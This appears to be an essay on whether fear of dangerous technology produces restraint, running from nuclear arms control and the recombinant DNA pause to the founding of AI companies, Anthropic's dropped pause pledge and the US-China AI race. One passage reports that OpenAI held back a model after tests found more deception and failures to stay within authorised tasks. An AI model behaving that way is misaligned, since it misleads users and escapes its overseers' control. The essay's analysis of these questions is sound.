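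The leaders also could not ensure that everyone who had a nuclear weapon would be as cautious as they were. On 27 October, American fighters took off in Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia, and Blanton reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* that they carried nuclear-tipped missiles. An interview in HistoryNet describes Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes, whose commanders had orders to defend their vessels but only vague instructions on how. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that recent histories tend to attribute the outcome to luck. Fear helped to start the crisis and later helped to end it, but while it lasted, avoiding nuclear war depended on officers whom neither leader could contact.

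During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". According to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, the scare influenced how both sides behaved for the next 27 years. But it did not make them disarm. Moscow greatly enlarged its missile force over the following decade, partly so that it would never again have to back down from weakness, though it had already been planning an expansion before the crisis.

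### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that the Cuban missile crisis increased both superpowers' interest in a ban. But the Soviet Union had already proposed one in 1955, and all three countries stopped testing in late 1958. The pause ended in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese).

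Much of the pressure for a test ban came from a more ordinary fear, that fallout was contaminating food. This worry spread around the world after an American test in 1954 showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. (A government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths.) Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China. Khrushchev had quarrelled with China too, and he dreaded a West German bomb. These fears of rivals pushed the superpowers towards a treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

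Fear did not settle the argument about inspections. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the open air, but an underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory and later considered 8 to 10 enough to deter cheating. By early 1963, Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He regarded any more as spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later admitted that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

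A few months after nearly going to war, the American and Soviet governments could not settle a difference of two or three inspection visits a year. In July 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in ten days to ban all others. To win the support of the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories.

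Kimball and Boese point out that the treaty then reduced the pressure for further agreements, because it removed the most visible part of the arms race. The public had been afraid of fallout, and most of the fallout stopped. Countries kept improving the weapons, which were the greater danger, through underground tests.

### The plan for international control

Governments had tried something far more ambitious in 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that failure would make everyone "the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

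His plan was based on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser. The committee thought inspectors could not police atomic industries run by individual countries, so it proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine and do all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the committee's scheme as relying more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

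Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and left most mining to private companies. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet counterproposal likewise asked the other side to give up its advantage first. It required all countries to destroy their atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any. It also left each country to punish its own violators.

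*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The hardest cause to remove was the conflict between openness and safety. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and therefore what to bomb. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

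Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that the people in charge shared little dread of the bomb, although this story is often told as one in which shared dread lost to distrust. Scientists and much of the public were frightened, but most American policymakers were thinking no more than about ten years ahead and expected to win any arms race. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, did not think the Soviets had the industry to copy it. Stalin did not appear to fear either the bomb or a race, and meant to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe list far greater worry about an arms race among policymakers as one of the very different circumstances in which control might have succeeded.

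Because leaders felt so little fear, the episode provides little evidence about what great fear among them can achieve. It does show that fear among scientists and in the press can easily fail to spread to the people who make decisions. It also shows that fear of the technology can be used to argue for war. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted Baruch's plan.

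### Reagan's turn

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and to let in each other's inspectors. Ronald Reagan had taken office in 1981 promising to build up American forces, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". That October he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw it the following month. By then Reagan had also been briefed on the Pentagon's plans for nuclear war, and NATO had held its Able Archer exercise. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests Americans and Russians shared.

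The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that these events frightened Reagan into changing course. The timing supports her in part, because the speech came more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power and so cannot have been a response to him. But historians including Paul Lettow have found that Reagan hated nuclear weapons long before 1983. In April 1982 he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". His secretary of state, George Shultz, had also been pressing for better relations for months, and 1984 was an election year.

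Reagan's diary is also ambiguous. He wrote that the film made him want to do everything possible to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, so he took his dread as a reason both for more missiles and for fewer.

Ordinary people were also frightened, and many of them organised. The freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 it helped bring about a million people to a rally in New York, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement, gives it much of the credit for the later treaties. Yet in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The protests in Western Europe had a clearer effect. Partly in response to them, Reagan proposed in November 1981 that neither side keep any intermediate-range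 missiles on land. Many officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did, but the proposal became the basis of the 1987 INF Treaty.

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues gave another reason to fear nuclear war. Their calculations, published in *Science*, suggested that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents for weeks or months, even in summer. If they were right, a country that struck first could destroy itself even if the other side never fired back.

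Nuclear winter would weaken the case for pre-emptive attack. In the earlier example, a government that was nearly certain of an enemy attack did better to strike, because a simultaneous strike (−80) was less bad than waiting while the rival struck (−100). If nuclear winter makes both outcomes worth −100, and striking a waiting rival worth −95, then attacking is never better than waiting, even for a government that is sure war is coming, and Castro's argument for striking first no longer works.

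The science of nuclear winter was less certain than the publicity suggested. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model, found much milder cooling and thought human extinction very unlikely. More recent models have again predicted severe cooling and famine. Gorbachev said years later that the research had strongly influenced him, but the Pentagon argued in 1985 that the risk of nuclear winter made deterrence and missile defence more important. The 1987 INF Treaty shows little sign of the research's influence, because it removed only about 4 per cent of the superpowers' warheads, and the rest could still have burned every large city on both sides.

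Reagan's change of tone did not produce an agreement by itself. The Soviet negotiators had walked out in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and talks resumed only in 1985. Historians who credit Gorbachev point to his need to spend less on weapons, to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and to his decision in February 1987 to stop making a treaty conditional on limits to American missile defence. Supporters of Reagan's build-up argue that Soviet fear of the United States led to disarmament, because the missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets in minutes and Moscow was willing to bargain for their removal.

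These explanations could all be partly right. Fear of nuclear war probably explains why Reagan and Gorbachev wanted a deal more than their predecessors had, and Gorbachev's concessions better explain why they reached one in 1987. Under the treaty, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors lived outside a missile factory in each country, which Khrushchev would have considered spying. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

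### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work without waiting for a treaty. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied.

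In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

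The pause on recombinant DNA experiments was unusually easy to keep. Only a small number of laboratories had the skills, and most of their leaders knew one another. A scientist who broke the pause would have wanted to publish the results, since there was little other reward, and publishing would have exposed the breach to colleagues and funders. Waiting delayed their work by a few months, but competitors were waiting too. An accident would also have threatened the scientist's own staff and family first. Berg later warned that such agreements would be much harder to reach once corporate scientists dominated a field.

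Asilomar is good evidence that fear can slow research, but it gives little reason to believe that the delay prevented a disaster. The organisms people feared never appeared, and the authorities began relaxing the rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, came to regard the pause as a mistake. Asilomar also restrained only those who were willing to comply. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

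### Sears's comparison

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why the great powers have agreed to treat some dangers as threats to all humanity but not others. He compared two ways leaders describe a danger. They can say that humanity must protect itself from a technology or problem, which calls for mutual restraint, or that their nation must protect itself from an enemy, which calls for getting ahead of that enemy. According to an abstract of his thesis reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears concluded that common action fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat."

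He named three conditions that affect which description prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how influential the people promoting each description are at home, and what leaders themselves believe. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases that he considered. The ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons were at least partial successes. The failures included the 1946 control plan, climate change and artificial intelligence.

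Other researchers dispute the scoring. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that the ban on biological weapons was a success, given how extensively the Soviet Union cheated, and suggests adding the limits on missile defences as a better example of agreement between great powers. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to have nuclear weapons treated as a threat to all humanity has succeeded. There are only ten cases, so rescoring two or three could change the pattern.

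Sears's conclusion also risks being circular. If the only sign that leaders feared the enemy more than catastrophe is that they failed to cooperate, their fear cannot explain the failure. A researcher would have to measure both fears from private papers or speeches that predate the outcome. The evidence from 1946 meets this standard fairly well, because Zaidi and Dafoe cite what officials believed about the bomb and Soviet industry before the talks collapsed.

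The successes also required little sacrifice. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and countries with the bomb benefited from stopping others from getting it. Concern for humanity and national advantage both favoured restraint in each case, so these cases can't show that concern for humanity was what mattered. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, regards the two motives as intertwined, since no nation can survive the collapse of civilisation.

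### How much checking an agreement needs

Fear of the technology was most effective where cheating was hard to hide or brought little advantage. A simple calculation shows how these conditions affect one another. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 4 to a government, as mutual restraint was in the arming game, and that cheating undetected is worth 5 if the advantage is slight and 100 if it is decisive. If the other side catches the cheat, the agreement collapses and both sides arm. That outcome is worth 2 in an ordinary rivalry and −100 if both believe that it will end in disaster. Cheating then pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least:

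| Advantage from cheating | Mutual arming is an ordinary rivalry | Mutual arming is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 33% | 1% |
| Decisive | 98% | 48% |

The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed international control of atomic energy. Leaders thought that the bomb could be decisive and that they could live with an arms race, so they needed almost perfect inspections, which Stalin would never have allowed. A ban on open-air nuclear tests was easier to agree on because these tests offered only a modest advantage over underground ones and anyone with the right instruments could detect them.

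Moving from the left column to the right shows that fear of the technology can make much weaker checks sufficient, though some checks are still needed. McNamara reasoned similarly during the test ban debate when he said that the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with one, even though the Soviets might cheat.

The right-hand column assumes, however, that the other side would abandon the agreement if it discovered a violation. A government that dreads an arms race has a reason to overlook cheating. After 1963, radioactive gas from underground tests sometimes drifted across borders, which may have breached the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) found that both superpowers avoided criticising each other in public. A government that expected such leniency would have less to fear from cheating. Private channels help because a government can use them to complain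 or ask for an explanation without a public break.

Timing makes these conditions harder to meet. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that states find it hardest to cooperate over a technology when it is new, because they are uncertain about it and their abilities differ so much. The obstacles shrink later, but by then economies and institutions have grown up around the technology. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, finds this pattern in the history of the bomb. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the argument, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted that nuclear war could threaten everyone, governments had come to rely on nuclear weapons to prevent smaller wars.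 Many Americans and Russians have since told pollsters that a nuclear war might well kill them, but few name it among their country's main problems, apparently because it seems far off and they see nothing they can do about it.

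## AI companies founded out of fear of AI

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, all had founders or early backers who thought AI might destroy humanity. Emails and private notes that record some of their reasoning at the time became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Historians usually wait decades for such papers. But the record is selective, because lawyers on each side used the documents that helped their case, and OpenAI published others to defend itself.

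### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010 to "solve intelligence". R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) lists Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund among its early investors. According to Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Thiel donated to the Singularity Institute, a charity built around Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence, and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Landau-Taylor calls Tallinn the most important donor in Yudkowsky's circle.

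The warnings therefore helped DeepMind raise its first money. They may not have been the reason for every investment, since Thiel also invests for profit. But at least one founder, Legg, shared the fear. He later put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

### The email about Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk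 v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

In a few lines, Altman went from fearing the technology to fearing a rival, because he believed nobody could stop AI. Someone who thinks a dangerous technology is inevitable sees no point in opposing it and can only choose who builds it. Altman and Musk did little to test that belief. In June, Altman advised holding back a planned letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

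Fear also shaped the plans for the laboratory. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and a nonprofit foundation to own the technology. In November he proposed requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. OpenAI opened in December 2015.

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told a jury in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk was suing at the time, and the story leaves out Altman's email. Musk's own email from April 2016 is better evidence. In it he said they had created OpenAI because AI was double-edged and no single company or person should control it.

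### How well the founders judged DeepMind

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating a general intelligence would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which resembles McNamara's rule of planning for the worst plausible case.

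DeepMind's lead was real, unlike the Soviet Union's supposed missile lead in 1960, so this race was not based on a mistake. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that Google's other AI laboratory had about 100,000 graphics chips, compared with OpenAI's 600. DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs.

The founders had much less evidence for their view of what DeepMind would do with its lead. Nando de Freitas, who worked there for more than a decade, called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said its staff were simply scientists trying to do good things with intelligence. He was defending his old colleagues, and even if he was right about them, Google's managers could still have misused the technology. But the emails contain no evidence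 of a plan to rule.

OpenAI's founders soon feared one another too. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that Musk's terms for a new company could let Musk himself become a dictator. Musk left the board in 2018 and later started xAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Distrust of whoever was ahead kept leading people to start competitors, and in models of AI races, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous.

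The same people also tried to avoid a reckless race. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire" race. That April the company's charter promised that it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

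Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Musk at Tesla, warned him that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it kept publishing its research but could not compete seriously with Google, because Google could copy every advance at a larger scale.

### The charge that the warnings backfired

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, argues that people who warned about superintelligence brought about what they wanted to prevent. They spread the idea that superintelligence was achievable and enormously powerful, and ambitious people acted on it. By his account, Yudkowsky's arguments and a conference on AI safety inspired OpenAI's founders. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Anthropic later received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency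 exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of the movement also openly encouraged talented people to join AI companies.

Landau-Taylor says this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the campaign whether raising awareness might set off an arms race. Both had heard the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the danger. This is his recollection of private conversations, though he names the position one of the leaders held.

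He concedes one flaw in that prediction. He had imagined researchers competing with foreign governments, as in the space race, but the actual competition was between American companies seeking profit. This weakens the claim that fear drove the race, though a warning could still have attracted people who saw only the opportunity.

A larger problem is that Landau-Taylor's argument supports only half of the claim that the warnings made catastrophe more likely. He argues that they brought AI sooner, but he rejects the idea that its earlier arrival made it more dangerous. He thinks American institutions are decaying, so a delay could easily leave the country less able to cope. If he believed superintelligence was coming soon, he would want it sooner. On his view, then, the campaigners failed by their own standard but did not necessarily make the world less safe.

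Many people who want to slow AI want time for research on controlling it. That research accumulates even while institutions decline, so their reason doesn't depend on better government. If the research is making progress, speeding up AI does harm, and Landau-Taylor's history is more damning than he concludes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes a similar charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks people who announced that AGI was near gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments that the technology was vital to national survival. He thinks this is partly why the Pentagon is determined to use AI from Anthropic and its rivals in war, where he fears unreliable systems could cause escalation and many deaths.

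Marcus offers little evidence about what officials had read or believed, and says only that hype was perhaps part of the reason. Officials could also see what the products did. His complaint that the warnings oversold AI is much weaker now, because after the advances of 2026 AI can do much of what he said it couldn't. But his main argument doesn't depend on the warnings being false, since a government might want a technology even more if the alarming claims about its power were true.

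Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and that those who did had convinced themselves that all would be well. This is hard to test if starting a company counts as proof of not having understood. Their answer also partly supports Landau-Taylor, because some listeners were moved mainly by the warning that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, and less by the warning that nobody knew how to control it.

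### Would somebody else have built it?

A common defence of the founders is that AI was coming anyway. The main technical breakthrough had little to do with fear of extinction. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a neural network, trained on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, that far outperformed its rivals at recognising images. Large companies then had an obvious commercial reason to invest. Google submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the most productive universities submitted between 20 and 30 each, according to figures Karpathy passed on in January 2018.

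Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also followed DeepMind, but he described a business opportunity rather than a threat to humanity. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he recalled being interested in promising advances in fields such as translation and looking for a way to take part.

This makes it very likely that someone would have built powerful AI without OpenAI, but not that they would have built it as soon. Google had described a conversational system called LaMDA in 2021, but it didn't open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. So OpenAI probably sped up the public race. It is unclear by how much, because another start-up might have released a chatbot a year later and put the same pressure on Google.

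DeepMind's case is harder to judge. Its first investors took a risk on a small company with no product, and without them it might have closed or found other money. Google might then have built a similar team from the researchers it was already hiring. We can't tell from documents which would have happened, and the earlier the change we imagine, the less the resulting world would resemble ours.

Musk's account of his own behavior is evidence that fear can slow AI development and that belief in a race can undo that effect. In June 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. He then decided that it was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator. However, he gave this account after founding xAI, and he had pressed for speed at OpenAI in 2016, so he was not holding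 back the whole time.

### Money

Another reply to Landau-Taylor is that the companies raced for profit. In private notes from September 2017, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions" (Roytburg, *Musk vs. Altman*, 2026). He testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and it never decided whether the company had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

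OpenAI's founders probably weren't motivated by money alone, since they started it as a nonprofit in 2015 and its draft announcement included a warning to researchers that the pay was low. But they wanted to beat Google, and they soon needed money to do it. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When DeepMind tried to hire away the first recruits, OpenAI raised each recruit's salary by $100,000. By 2018 Brockman was reporting some interest in donating to the project and a great deal of interest in investing in it.

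Donors worried about AI gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, including about $38 million from Musk. Investors who wanted a return supplied the billions that followed. As with the atomic bomb, fear of a rival seems to have mattered more in starting the project than in continuing it. Some people were motivated by both fear and profit. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial return had led them to neglect the question of who would control AGI.

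### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think the companies' talk of doom was never sincere. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay in January 2026 about the dangers of AI. The magazine calls Amodei's essay "a pitch deck too", because investors may like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history and that its makers are the responsible ones.

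The dates are suggestive but prove little, because a company can rarely arrange a funding round of that size in seventeen days. If fear sold AI, one would also expect the whole industry to spread it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called Musk's fears "hysterical", and the heads of Amazon and Nvidia have been similarly dismissive.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory that fear of extinction from AI is a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he said this fear goes back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly desperate, because they expect to build something that scares them within a few years and don't believe anyone can stop the race. He said they are also motivated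 by the belief that somebody else will build it if they don't, the desire for a great deal of money, and, for some, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

People feared AI before these companies existed, so the companies did not invent the concern, though they could still be exploiting it. Altman warned about AI before he had an AI company to promote, which is better evidence that he was sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect something in between, that founders in 2015 could attract tens of millions of dollars by talking about the end of the world to funders who took the idea more seriously than the founders did. If so, the founders' sincerity matters less, because frightened donors would have funded the laboratory either way.

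### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic builds the technology it fears because it thinks others would build it less carefully. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which competition would favour safety. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require, and the company committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

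Some evidence suggests that it did. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require something similar. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Still, a developer without a leading model would probably have found it harder to set an example.

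On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, citing competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace" and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

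Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If every rival near the frontier can make such a case, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when a pause might be most needed but would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

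This is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a commitment to safety, because the company says so. But the change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and according to the policy, the situation the company fears had not yet arisen. The old commitment also allowed exceptions. The first version permitted looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, extended this to any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 had a similar clause, though OpenAI promised to announce any loosening and to remain more protective than the rival.

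Clauses like these can spread one company's carelessness to the others. Each company may relax its safeguards only because another has, and then become the example that a third points to. Safeguards are also hard to judge from outside, so a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to assume that its competitors' are weak.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Washington had turned against regulation. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company, since according to a RAND report it is not currently possible to protect a model from theft by the most capable states. Williams and Freund add that a promise to pause gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous. They were unhappy about the change at first, but came to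 prefer an honest policy to a commitment they doubted Anthropic would have kept. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system does what its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI wrote in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

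This counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI held back a finished product even though it had strong rivals and no treaty bound any of them. The delay seems to have done little harm to its competitive position. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI found to be roughly tied with the most capable model then available.

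But concern about catastrophe may not have been the only reason. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so caution served OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI was also under unusual public pressure, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month set off widespread alarm about AI. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that seemed dangerous only to its builders. A company can also survive a wait of weeks much more easily than the open-ended pause that Anthropic no longer promises.

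### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

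Steven Pinker was one of the signers. He could sign without sharing the fear of AI, because a company can fail to act on its own warnings whether or not they are true.

The description of Anthropic's behaviour is largely fair. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself unaided. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. The company has kept developing more capable models.

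Anthropic's answer to this charge, given in its February policy, is that the world would be in more danger if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not. That can be true, so warning of a danger while building it is not necessarily hypocritical. But the argument depends on how much more dangerous the rivals are and how much Anthropic's presence speeds them up. In the earlier example of two evenly matched developers, hurrying reduced total risk only if the rival was more than twice as likely as the hurrying developer to cause a disaster. Anthropic's policy gives no such comparison, and the company's rivals include OpenAI, which has since withheld a model on safety grounds.

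The policy says the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which AI developers must prove their systems safe, and whether they have done so. Williams and Freund think a company that believes this should press governments harder than Anthropic has for stronger rules.

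## Governments and the race between the United States and China

American officials defend fast AI development with much the same argument as Anthropic, but the rival they fear is China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in a June 2024 essay. He feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule permanent and wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead.

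He also thought a lead would make the technology safer. With a "healthy lead", he wrote, the United States could "cash in" part of it to spend time on alignment, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

President Trump's administration has mostly tried to win the race by removing obstacles. It revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025. That December, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework*, Trump declared a policy of sustaining "global AI dominance" with as few rules as possible and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. In September 2026 he predicted that one side would win the race and the other would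 lose it, with probably no prize for coming second (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

Aschenbrenner's plan makes AI safer only if the leading country really does spend its lead on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it would, because the administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that China might attack before the United States finished. (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.)

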